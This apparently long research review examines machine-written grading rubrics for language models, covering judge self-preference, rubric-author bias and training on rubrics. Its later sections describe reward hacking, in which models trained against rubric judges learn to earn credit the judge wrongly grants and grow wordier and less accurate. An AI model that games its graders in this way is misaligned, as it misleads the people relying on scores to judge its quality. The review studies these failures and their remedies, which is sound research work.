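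Low transfer doesn't prove the machine criteria are wrong. Editing answers to meet the physicians' rubric hardly improved their scores under the machine rubrics either, so the two kinds of rubric seem mainly to reward different things once an answer is fairly good. Two physicians might also write rubrics that transfer poorly to each other. HealthBench's physicians often disagreed about whether a borderline answer met a criterion, and they may disagree even more about which criteria to write. Testing transfer between two physicians' rubrics would be the best way to find out whether 11% is low.

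### Why matching and correlation missed the difference

Skalnes and colleagues also tried four older measures on the same rubrics. All results fell between about 0.3 and 0.75, and few of the differences between the three rubric writers were statistically significant. The rubrics looked moderately good by these measures, with no sign that they worked better in one direction than the other.

For example, suppose a machine rubric and an expert rubric have eight criteria each. They share four, and the rest are unrelated. Four existing answers meet one, two, three and four of the shared criteria, respectively, and none of the others.

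| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of expert criteria that the machine rubric matches | 50% |
| Correlation between the two scores across the four answers | 1.0 |
| Gain under the expert rubric when the best answer meets every machine criterion | 0% |
| Loss under the expert rubric when the best answer fails every machine criterion | 100% |

The correlation is perfect because the existing answers differ only in the criteria that both rubrics share. No answer meets any of the other eight criteria, so those don't affect it. Matching shows that half the criteria differ, but not which criteria the answers already meet. The best answer already meets all the shared ones, so each further criterion it met would raise its score under only one rubric, although it could still lose points under both.

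The pattern seems similar on HealthBench, where a model rated each machine criterion's similarity to the closest physician-written criterion from 0 to 9. The average was about 4.5 for criteria that GPT-5.6-Terra's answers already met and about 3.5 for those they failed. The requirements that both a physician and a language model think of are probably the more obvious ones, which a strong model already meets.

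In the made-up example, a machine rubric would be a much better target for a weak answer. Editing the worst answer to meet it would add the three shared criteria that the answer lacks, a gain of 3 ÷ 7, or 43%. The evidence for this on HealthBench is mixed. Skalnes and colleagues found the same asymmetry with answers from most other models, but not with those from Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20, neither of which was the weakest model in the study.

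Another older check is whether a physician's answer scores higher under a rubric than a deliberately bad answer, which a small model wrote to satisfy the rubric for a different question. Even under physicians' own rubrics, the physician's answer scored higher only about 60% of the time, so failing this check may not mean that a machine rubric is bad. Tkachenko and colleagues also found that the human-written answers in HealthBench don't score highly under its expert rubrics.

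### Detecting decline and setting a target

These results support using a machine-written rubric to detect a serious decline. If an update to a medical assistant made its answers lose much of what physicians want, all three models' rubrics would probably detect it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rubrics did this best, showing a loss about 10 percentage points larger than the others', but only Opus-5's showed a clear gain in the other direction. The best rubric for detecting a decline may therefore not be the best target for improving answers.

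Small declines in the machine score are harder to interpret. About half the time, making an answer fail one more machine criterion did not change its score on the physicians' rubric. A small decline could easily be a false alarm, so someone should read a sample of the answers before acting on it.

A machine rubric looks much less useful as a target, at least for answers that are already good. A developer who revised a prompt until every answer met Qwen3.8-27B's criteria might raise the score a lot without making any improvement that a physician would recognise. Opus-5's rubrics would work somewhat better, which suggests that stronger rubric writers may narrow the gap.

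Skalnes and colleagues tested only rubrics that models wrote from the question alone. Example answers might help a model find the less obvious criteria that good answers still fail. This is more likely if the model compares the best answers with each other, as in Zhang and colleagues' method, than if it compares the best with the worst. Editing answers to meet the resulting rubrics would be an easy way to test this.

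Machine-written rubrics did worst on HealthBench at detecting small improvements, which Sun and colleagues emphasise as a strength of BoRP. If BoRP has the same weakness, a drop in its satisfaction score during an A/B test would be more reliable evidence than a rise. The pattern may not carry over, because BoRP measures users' approval rather than medical quality. Sun and colleagues could check by editing a few hundred answers so that they score higher and asking users whether they prefer the new versions.

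## Whether a rubric carries its author's biases

In the HealthBench tests, Opus-5's rubrics worked better as a target than Qwen3.8-27B's, so it matters which model writes the rubric. Models differ in their preferences as well as their skill. A model may favor headings, or answers phrased the way it would phrase them, and if its rubric includes that preference, every score will reflect it.

### Three points of entry

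Bias can enter when a model chooses the examples, when a model writes the criteria and when a judge applies them. BoRP uses Qwen models for all three steps. A small one ranks and scores the conversations, and Qwen3-Max writes the rubric. Alibaba develops Qwen, so the assistant being graded may well be a Qwen model too.

Bias in choosing examples does the most harm when the examples come from several models. If the judge in Zhang and colleagues' method overrates its own family's answers, the rubric writer will keep learning from those answers. BoRP's conversations all come from one assistant, so its index can't favour one company's answers over another's. It could still favour some users, such as those who write in a language Qwen handles well. Ranking the same conversations with a small model from another family would show how much the extremes depend on Qwen.

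Qwen3-Max's wordiness scores matched human scores more closely when it used the rubric it had written than when it used the official one. Its rubric may be clearer, in which case any judge should do better with it. Or the rubric may describe the criteria Qwen3-Max already uses, so that Qwen3-Max applies it more consistently and a judge from another company gains nothing. Giving both rubrics to a Claude or Gemini judge would be an easy way to find out.

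### Models applying their own rubrics

There is some evidence against the second explanation. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) tested five models with a framework they call GER-Eval. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 and are now old, wrote rubrics and applied them to chat answers, dialogue, and news and biomedical summaries. To measure consistency, the researchers had each model score the same texts with and without graded examples in the prompt and compared the scores.

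They conclude that models interpret their own rubrics best, human rubrics moderately well and other models' rubrics worst. Their figures don't support the first claim, because models scored no more consistently with their own rubrics than with human ones. Averaged over all models and datasets, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.71 with the models' own rubrics and 0.76 with human rubrics.

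Agreement between models depended mostly on the task. When several models applied the same machine-written rubric to dialogue, alpha ranged from 0.39 to 0.81 across the criteria. It was high for coherence and lowest for creativity and humour, which people also find hard to agree on. On biomedical summaries it was close to zero for nearly every criterion, whether GPT-4o or Llama had written the rubric.

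The models most likely couldn't judge biomedical summaries well under any rubric, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Even with human rubrics, their scores on these summaries had a correlation of at most 0.30 with people's.

### Three teachers, one preference

A more direct way to study authorship is to give several models the same material and compare what they write. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for a system that judges generated and edited images. It gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna the same 400 image comparisons and told them which image people had preferred in each.

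| Pair of teachers | Average overlap between their rubrics |
|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 0.608 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.540 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.453 |
| Average | 0.534 |

The rubrics generally had only three or four dimensions, so two teachers typically agreed on about two of them. Kan and colleagues consider this substantial agreement and point out that different criteria can validly support the same preference. That is true, but it is also the problem, because two rubrics can both explain why people preferred one image of a cranberry bog and then rank the next two images differently. The human label shows only which image people preferred, so the reasons in each rubric come from the teacher that wrote it.

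The comparison also lacks a baseline of two rubrics by the same teacher, so some of the difference between Gemini and GPT may be ordinary variation between drafts. Kan and colleagues measured this variation for the model they trained, using a different measure of similarity. Two of its rubrics for the same request scored about 0.76 to 0.80, but rubrics for different types of request still scored 0.56 to 0.61. Image rubrics evidently have a lot in common whatever the request, so an overlap of about half isn't strong evidence that the teachers have similar standards.

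### Rationalising the label

Telling the teacher which example is better also risks producing a rubric that, as in CDRRM, reproduces the preference without capturing the reason for it. If people preferred one of two answers about a child's rash because it named the right illness, a teacher that can't identify the illness may write a rubric that rewards that answer's warmth instead.

Kan and colleagues gave the teacher the label so that its own errors wouldn't limit the rubrics. They discarded every rubric whose scores contradicted the label, but a teacher given the label can easily produce scores that match it. BoRP has the same weakness, because its prompt labels the conversations as good or bad. If the index had picked the wrong conversations as good, Qwen3-Max would probably still have identified strengths in them.

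Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, raise a related objection to contrasting answers, a method both of them had helped to develop for OpenRubrics. A contrast can hide whatever the two answers share. If neither answer about the rash explains when to go to hospital, comparing them gives the teacher no reason to require it. Their new system, ReVeR, keeps the label away from the teacher:

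1. DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes a rubric from the request alone.
2. It grades the two answers in separate sessions, without knowing which one people preferred.
3. The software keeps the rubric and both gradings only if the preferred answer scored higher.

Liu and Wang call this label-blind generation. The label can't influence a rubric's wording, only whether the rubric stays in the training data. Of 41,388 pairs, 73.2% passed this filter. In about a fifth of all pairs, the teacher's scores favoured the answer that people had rejected. Some of those labels and gradings were probably wrong. Still, a teacher given the label would presumably have written a rubric to justify it in most of these cases.

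Label-blind generation doesn't remove the author's biases, because DeepSeek still chooses the criteria and the filter keeps the cases where its preferences happen to match the label. The teacher also works without real answers, though seeing them helped a lot in Shen and colleagues' experiments. A compromise would be to show the teacher both answers without the label and use the label only as a filter. BoRP could do something similar by giving Qwen3-Max the six conversations in random order and asking it to sort them before explaining the difference.

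Liu and Wang compared their trained rubric writer with two that learned from contrasts. The F1 scores below measure how well each writer's criteria match those of RubricBench's experts.

| Rubric writer | Chat | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM-8B, trained on contrasts | 22.8 | 32.2 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B, trained on contrasts | 23.6 | 34.9 |
| ReVeR, label-blind | 32.1 | 46.3 |
| ReVeR after further training on preferences | 27.0 | 38.1 |

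ReVeR's lead over the other two is hard to attribute to label-blindness, because the systems also differ in their underlying models and prompts, and because RubricBench's experts, like ReVeR, wrote their rubrics from the request alone.

The last row is more informative. Liu and Wang trained the rubric writer further by rewarding it whenever its rubric led the judge to the preferred answer. Although the writer never saw a label, this pressure to match the labels made its rubrics less like the experts'. General qualities such as accuracy replaced strict requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish. The rubrics picked the preferred answer about as often as before (52.3% on chat, down from 52.7%, and 62.1% on instruction following, up from 61.0%).

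### Judges and their own answers

The best evidence of bias concerns the judge. Pombal and colleagues tested 12 models as judges of their own and each other's answers. A judge that passes many of its own failures may simply be lenient, so they compared this with how often it passes the failures of unrelated models:

ratio = (share of its own failed criteria that the judge marks as met) ÷ (average share for unrelated models).

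If a judge wrongly passes 12% of its own failures and 8% of other models' failures, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio below 1 means the judge wrongly passes its own failures less often than other models' failures.

The calculation requires knowing which criteria an answer really failed. Pombal and colleagues therefore used two benchmarks on which a program can check every criterion. IFEval contains instructions such as using no commas. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and each criterion is a test that the code should pass. The judge reads the code and decides whether it would pass, and running the test shows whether the judge was right. On HealthBench, where no program can check the physicians' criteria, they used the majority vote of five large judges.

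| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.06 | 2.21 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench is very high, but GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge there, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A judge that rarely errs has a very small denominator, so its ratio can be large even if it passes few of its own failures. For example, a judge that passed 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' would have a ratio of 20. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 could easily be due to chance, because its 95% interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53.

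A strong model's bugs may also be subtler than a weak model's. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the code by how often the 12 judges misjudged it. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 among the hardest code and 7 among somewhat easier code. General difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but some bugs may be hard for GPT-5 in particular, since it might not have written a bug it could detect.

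Blind spots of this kind would be a problem for machine-written rubrics. If a model hasn't learned that an answer should include a question about drug allergies, it will omit that question from both its answers and its rubrics, and no judge using those rubrics will check for it. By contrast, a judge that only recognised and favoured its own style could still grade another model's answers fairly.

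Self-preference was generally smaller on HealthBench, and Llama 4 Maverick clearly graded itself more strictly than it graded others. The effect on final scores can still be large. Compared with how they graded other models, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 extra points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B almost 11. Self-preference was especially strong on penalties and on criteria about communication or emergency referrals, and weaker on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

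The ratios most relevant to BoRP, those for Qwen judges grading other Qwen models, ranged from 1.00 to 1.41 across the three benchmarks, so the bias was modest. BoRP's scorer also learns from expert-corrected scores, which should remove a constant tendency to mark too high. In an A/B test, such a tendency would affect both versions of the assistant equally unless one wrote more like Qwen.

### A medical test with and without a rubric

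Newer models also favour themselves. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising American physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. The researchers measured self-preference by comparing ranks for the same answer:

bias = (average rank from the seven other judges) − (rank from the answer's own author).

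A model's bias is the number of places higher it ranks its own answer than the other judges do on average. If it ranks the answer third and the others average fifth, the bias is 2. All eight models showed this bias, which averaged 1.22 places. It was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places, and smallest for Qwen3.8-27B, at 0.32.

The judges had scored each answer on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, verifiability and completeness before ranking it. For 100 randomly chosen questions, they ranked the answers again without these criteria. The bias was practically the same, at 1.26 places. Ansari and colleagues therefore suggest that rubric design is not an effective way to control self-preference.

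The test shows only that reading a broad rubric first doesn't make a judge impartial. A detailed checklist that determined the ranking might do better. The rubric in the test had five very general criteria and didn't determine the ranking. Judges were instructed to rank by overall clinical judgment, and their rankings could differ from their scores. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a five-point scale, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher.

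The physicians' review is unfinished, so it is also unclear who was right about the answers. A model presumably writes what it considers a good answer, so it may rank that answer highly because it is applying the same standard. That standard would also shape any rubric the model wrote.

Ansari and colleagues used one fixed rubric adapted from earlier research. Pombal and colleagues used criteria from existing benchmarks, including the physician-written ones in HealthBench. Both studies measure how a judge applies criteria that someone else wrote, so their figures can't show how much bias a model would add by writing the rubric itself.

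### Wording that predicts the verdict

A rubric's wording may influence verdicts regardless of the answer being graded. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a judge would mark a HealthBench criterion as met, using only the criterion's text and not the conversation or the answer. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on "met" and "unmet" verdicts, was between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

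Some criteria are harder to meet than others, and anyone who knew which ones could predict many of the verdicts without reading the answers. Most answers about a fever probably suggest seeing a doctor if it persists, and few give the dose for a child of a particular weight. Predictable verdicts therefore don't necessarily mean that the judge ignores the answers.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore also changed the answers. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one answer to meet a criterion and one to violate it, and the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, graded both. It graded both answers correctly in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, whereas random guessing would achieve 25%, and it graded both incorrectly in another 17.8%. Qwen2.5-7B is small and old, and Mistral-7B may not always have followed its instructions, although the researchers checked the answers by hand. A judge this weak has to rely on something other than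 the answer, quite possibly the wording of the criterion.

Another test reversed the criterion and kept the answer the same. The judge changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. These low rates are weaker evidence against the judge than they seem, because an unchanged verdict can be correct. If "recommends fluids" becomes "advises against fluids", an answer that doesn't mention fluids fails both. In most of the cases, the judge marked both versions as unmet.

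Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, so predictable verdicts aren't unique to machine-written rubrics. Such verdicts matter most for absolute scores. If a teacher habitually writes criteria that are easy to meet, every assistant will score well, but their ranking may not change.

### What the remedies achieve

Most remedies with a measured effect act on the judge. Pombal and colleagues had five large judges from different families vote on each criterion. On LiveCodeBench, this lowered the ratio from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's answers and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On IFEval, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

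GPT-5 favouring itself can't fully explain the remaining 4.18, because GPT-5 had only one vote in five and at least two other judges must also have passed each of the faulty criteria. Judges from different families often made the same mistakes, even on tests that every model's code had failed. A panel helps against one judge's favouritism but much less against errors that all the judges share. It also doesn't protect against a biased rubric, since all five judges would apply the same criteria.

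Hiding an answer's author from the judge makes little difference. When Ansari and colleagues told the judges who had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, found a small effect in the other direction. They used GPT-5.2 to write example answers, derive rubrics from them and judge a small model that was learning mathematics. When the judge could see where an answer came from, the trained model scored 3.27 points lower on a competition exam, a difference of about one problem out of 30.

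Hong and colleagues found a much larger effect when they changed the examples. Using one example answer instead of four lowered the score from 65.0 to 47.1. A rubric based on a single solution can easily penalise other valid solutions. But all four answers came from GPT-5.2, so a habit they all shared could still end up in the rubric.

| Remedy | Where it acts | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| A panel of five model families | Judging | GPT-5's ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18 on code, with no clear change on simple instructions |
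| A general rubric | Judging | Almost none (1.22 places with it, 1.26 without) |
| Hiding who wrote the answer | Judging | Small, and in opposite directions in two studies |
| Several example answers instead of one | Writing | 17.9 points on a mathematics exam |
| Hiding the label from the author | Writing | Not tested separately |
| Authors from several model families | Writing | They choose different criteria, but the effect on bias is unknown |

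When a program can check a criterion, using the program is better than any of these. One request in RubricBench asks for a college recommendation that contains the letter p at least 15 times. ReVeR's judge used a short program to count the letters, found 16 in one answer and 13 in the other, and chose correctly in all six runs. Rubric-ARM's judge had nearly the same criterion but relied on reading, and it chose the wrong answer every time. A letter-counting program isn't biased towards any model family, though someone still has to decide that the letter count matters.

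Using several authors seems promising because the three teachers in Kan and colleagues' test produced such different criteria. A developer could keep the criteria that at least two model families propose and have a person decide on the rest. This would remove one model's quirks but might also remove a good criterion that only one model proposed.

None of these studies measures how much bias a final human review removes from a machine-written rubric. Reviewers who start from a draft tend to stay close to it, so they would probably catch more bias if they listed their own criteria first.

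### Crossing author, judge and answer

Each existing experiment varies at most two of three roles: the rubric's author, the judge, and the source of the answers. Siro et al. varied the rubric's author and the judge. Pombal et al. and Ansari et al. varied the judge and the source of the answers. Skalnes et al. varied the rubric's author and tried answers from several models, but used one judge. An experiment that varied all three could measure how much of the bias comes from the rubric's author.

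Four model families could each write rubrics for 200 medical questions, answer the questions, and judge every answer under every rubric. Two separate groups of physicians would also write rubrics, and a third group would grade the answers without any rubric. The 19,200 machine gradings (six rubric authors, four judges, four answers and 200 questions) would be cheap. Most of the cost would be paying the physicians, who would write 400 rubrics and grade 800 answers.

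To isolate the author's effect, the researchers would look at a judge from a family that wrote neither the rubric nor the answers. Suppose Gemini is the judge and gives these made-up average scores:

| Author of the rubric | GPT's answers | Qwen's answers | GPT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 72 | 66 | +6 |
| Qwen | 68 | 69 | −1 |

The judge and the answers are the same in both rows, so the seven-point swing comes from the rubrics. If the physicians who used no rubric put GPT's answers three points ahead, GPT's rubric overstates that lead by three points and Qwen's understates it by four. Each model's rubric would then favour that model's answers.

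The same data could settle the question about Qwen3-Max. If its rubric were simply clearer, using it would bring judges from all four families closer to the physicians, whereas if it mainly reflected a shared outlook, only the Qwen judge would agree with them more. To study the choice of examples too, the researchers could have a model from each family pick the extreme answers and give all the selections to the same rubric author.

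### Experts by the same standard

Experts can go wrong at the same three points. Experts who supply critical incidents choose them from memory, and they usually know how things turned out. A pilot who knows that a mission failed can rationalise as easily as a teacher model that has seen the label. The finance experts' rubrics contained some errors and unreasonable requirements, and HealthBench's physicians often disagreed when they applied the criteria.

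Less evidence suggests that experts favour their own answers. The human-written answers in HealthBench don't score highly under the physicians' rubrics, so the physicians can't simply have described how they write. Physicians also don't automatically favour one company's model, whereas GPT-5 may be biased when it grades its own answers.

HealthBench drew on so many physicians that one physician's odd preference affects only a tiny part of the benchmark. If a single teacher model had written all the rubrics, its odd preferences could have affected every conversation. Using many physicians doesn't help with habits that most of them share, such as excessive caution. A company that relies on one in-house expert could end up with a rubric as idiosyncratic as a model's.

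## What happens when models are trained on machine-written rubrics

If a rubric rewards something it shouldn't, judges who use it will give some answers the wrong score. Training a model on that rubric does more damage, because the model learns to write more of whatever scores too high. But training needs thousands of rubrics, far more than experts can easily write, so developers have the most reason to use machine-written rubrics for training.

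### From score to reward

Most of the experiments below use a method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model in training writes several answers to one request, often 16, and a judge scores each of them with the rubric. The software then compares each answer with its group:

advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores.

The software adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, then moves on to other requests.

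A single mistake by the judge can make training encourage an answer it should discourage. Suppose four answers deserve scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The average is 0.525, so training should discourage the last answer. If the judge wrongly credits that answer with a criterion worth 0.2, its score rises to 0.6 and the average to 0.575. Training now encourages the worst answer and more strongly discourages the two that deserved 0.5.

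A grading error that affects one answer in a hundred hardly changes an average score, but if those answers score higher than the others during training, the model writes more of them and the error spreads. The model's answers also keep changing while the rubric stays the same, so the judge eventually applies it to answers unlike those it was written for. Skalnes and colleagues' editing test suggested that satisfying a machine rubric may do little to improve an answer that is already fairly good, and training optimizes answers for the rubric much more than a single edit does.

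### What an expert's answer adds

Gunjal and colleagues compared several sources of reward by training Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench requests and grading its responses to 1,000 others against the physicians' criteria.

| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric, just a mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| An expert's reference answer and a mark from 1 to 10 | 31.7% |
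| A rubric that a model wrote from the request alone | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from the request and the reference answer | 35.9% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

The machine-written rubrics did as well as the physicians' when the model writing them had a reference answer. Their 1.1-point lead means little, since what looks like the same set-up scored 37.2% in another of the paper's comparisons. Rubrics written without the reference answer did hardly better than showing the judge that answer and asking for a score. An expert therefore still takes part, but writes the reference answer instead of the rubric.

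Using a better model to write the rubrics helped less than adding reference answers. Without reference answers, scores ranged from 31.1% with rubrics by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 34.2% with rubrics by GPT-4o. With rubrics by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score was 31.9%.

One published rubric shows why it helps to give the model writing it a reference answer. The rubric is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 to avoid overcorrection, and the rubric makes that dose an essential criterion. A model writing the rubric from the question alone could easily have required 780.

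The same rubric has a badly worded pitfall that begins "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". A pitfall should be worded so that an answer meets it by avoiding a mistake, but this one describes the mistake, so a formula that applied it literally would reward an answer for leaving out the risks. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that good pitfalls are hard to generate with models, and leaving pitfalls out of training made no difference to the score.

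A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, also did worse than rubrics written for each request. This suggests that a BoRP rubric might also do worse as a reward, since it too applies to every conversation, although criteria derived from examples may be better than those on this list.

All of these scores could be somewhat inflated because GPT-4o-mini judged both the training and test answers in the main experiments. A model that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes during training would also have scored higher on the test.

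### Training on the best pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether comparing top answers, as their theorem recommends, improves training. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote and refined, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini applied them. After training, GPT-4.1 chose between the model's answers and those of Qwen3-8B, a finished version of the same model. They also tested the health and finance models on HealthBench and the finance part of PRBench, which both use experts' criteria.

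| Training | Health wins | HealthBench | Finance wins | PRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 0.172 | 5.8% | 0.174 |
| Imitating answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 0.300 | 26.0% | 0.222 |
| Rubrics from the request alone | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 0.269 |
| Refined with one pair from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 0.269 |
| Refined with one pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 0.284 |
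| Refined with four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% | 0.296 |
| Refined with four pairs from various leading models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 0.302 |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners, so the win rates could rise simply because the model learned GPT-4.1's preferences. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for both roles to rule out a mismatch between them. The expert benchmarks provide an independent check, and scores on them improve in nearly the same order as the win rates. On health questions, training with rubrics written from the request alone worked no better than imitating Gemini, so the whole advantage over imitation came from refining the rubrics.

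It is less clear how much of this came from the quality of the examples. One pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro beat one from Flash-Lite by 0.025 on HealthBench, about half of the total gain from refinement. The rest came with more rounds of revision and more varied answers. Zhang and colleagues didn't test four pairs from Flash-Lite or four rounds of revision without examples, so some of the gain may come from giving GPT-4.1 more chances to improve its draft.

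The better rubrics delayed the decline in performance during training but didn't prevent it. With rubrics from the request alone or from a single pair, win rates and benchmark scores peaked early and then fell quickly. With rubrics from four varied pairs, they fell much later.

### When the judge is wrong

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons for such a decline. The judge may mark a criterion as met when it isn't. Or the judge may apply every criterion correctly while the rubric leaves out something important. A better judge should fix the first problem but can't fix the second.

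The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated how much of the credit the model had earned on newly met criteria was rejected by all three panel members.

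With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrongly credited rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training score kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow. These figures are conservative, because a criterion counted as wrongly credited only if the whole panel agreed.

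The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, when they inferred a statement the answer never made, or when the answer was merely on the right topic. Narrow criteria, each with a single requirement, should prevent some of these errors.

Models can also learn to exploit rubrics written by experts. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with the physicians' own criteria. The training score rose while a panel of stronger judges gave the model lower scores. In one case, a patient asked how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether this varied by region. The rubric required the answer to ask where the patient lived. The answer only noted that guidelines differ, but the training judge gave it credit.

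Fan and Yoon tested how common this was by taking 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and having GPT-5.5 delete whatever the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, they gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. The required content made surprisingly little difference to the verdict. GPT-5.5 may sometimes have left traces of it, but probably not often enough to explain such high rates.

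### When the rubric is incomplete

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the medical model trained with the stronger judge against the original model. When the three panel members had the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The judges without a rubric also scored five qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Change after training |
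|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The model had learned to include more and had become less accurate. In a sample of 500 rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria that check whether statements are true or that forbid something. It is much easier to list what a good answer contains than all the ways an answer can go wrong. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for those that reward including something, and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for those that check truth or forbid something.

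These rubrics came from *RubricHub*, a collection of about 110,000 rubrics written by leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Each model drafted a rubric from the request and a reference answer, and the drafts were then merged. A model then compared two of the highest-scoring answers and added criteria that separate exceptional answers from excellent ones. These rubrics therefore come partly from extreme examples, in the same sense as Zhang and colleagues' rubrics, and models still exploited them.

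The lack of penalties was deliberate. *RubricHub* reports that a model trained with penalties scored 63.2 on HealthBench, compared with 66.2 without them, and attributes the difference to judges' poor accuracy in grading negative criteria. Omitting penalties was reasonable if HealthBench was the target, but Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that it had a downside HealthBench didn't detect.

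Comparing top answers may make the imbalance worse. Two excellent answers seldom contain a dangerous mistake, so a model comparing them is less likely to write a criterion against one. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, pairs from the weaker Flash-Lite prompted 56.5% of the edits that added penalties or prohibitions, even though pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro led to better training overall. This is a reason to also show the rubric writer some bad answers, as BoRP does.

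Physicians' rubrics have a milder form of the same problem. In HealthBench, 76.1% of the weight rewards including something and 22.5% guards against faults, which makes it a weaker check on training than it seems. The medical model trained with the stronger judge kept improving on HealthBench until training ended, but the panel without a rubric preferred the original model. *RubricHub*'s best model, with only 14 billion parameters, scored 69.3 on HealthBench compared with 67.2 for GPT-5, but that isn't enough to conclude that it gives better medical answers. Zhang and colleagues' results are more convincing because win rates in direct comparisons of answers rose along with HealthBench scores.

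Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once and had no people compare the answers. The panel might dislike long answers, although language models are more often biased toward them. The researchers also didn't train the same model on physicians' rubrics, so we can't tell how much of the decline comes from using machine-written criteria.

### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make a fixed rubric harder to exploit. At each training step, they ignore a random 30% or 50% of the criteria. They score all answers to the same request on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. If a model has found an easy way to satisfy "well-organised", such as opening every answer with bullet points, it earns credit for this only when that criterion is kept.

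The researchers trained Qwen3 models on *RubricHub* rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the models during training on questions from other sources. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%, while its score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. The table shows Claude's scores at this model size.

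| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. Even with half the criteria dropped, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The peak scores barely differ, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would gain little from dropout. It is most useful when the developer can't tell when the score has peaked.

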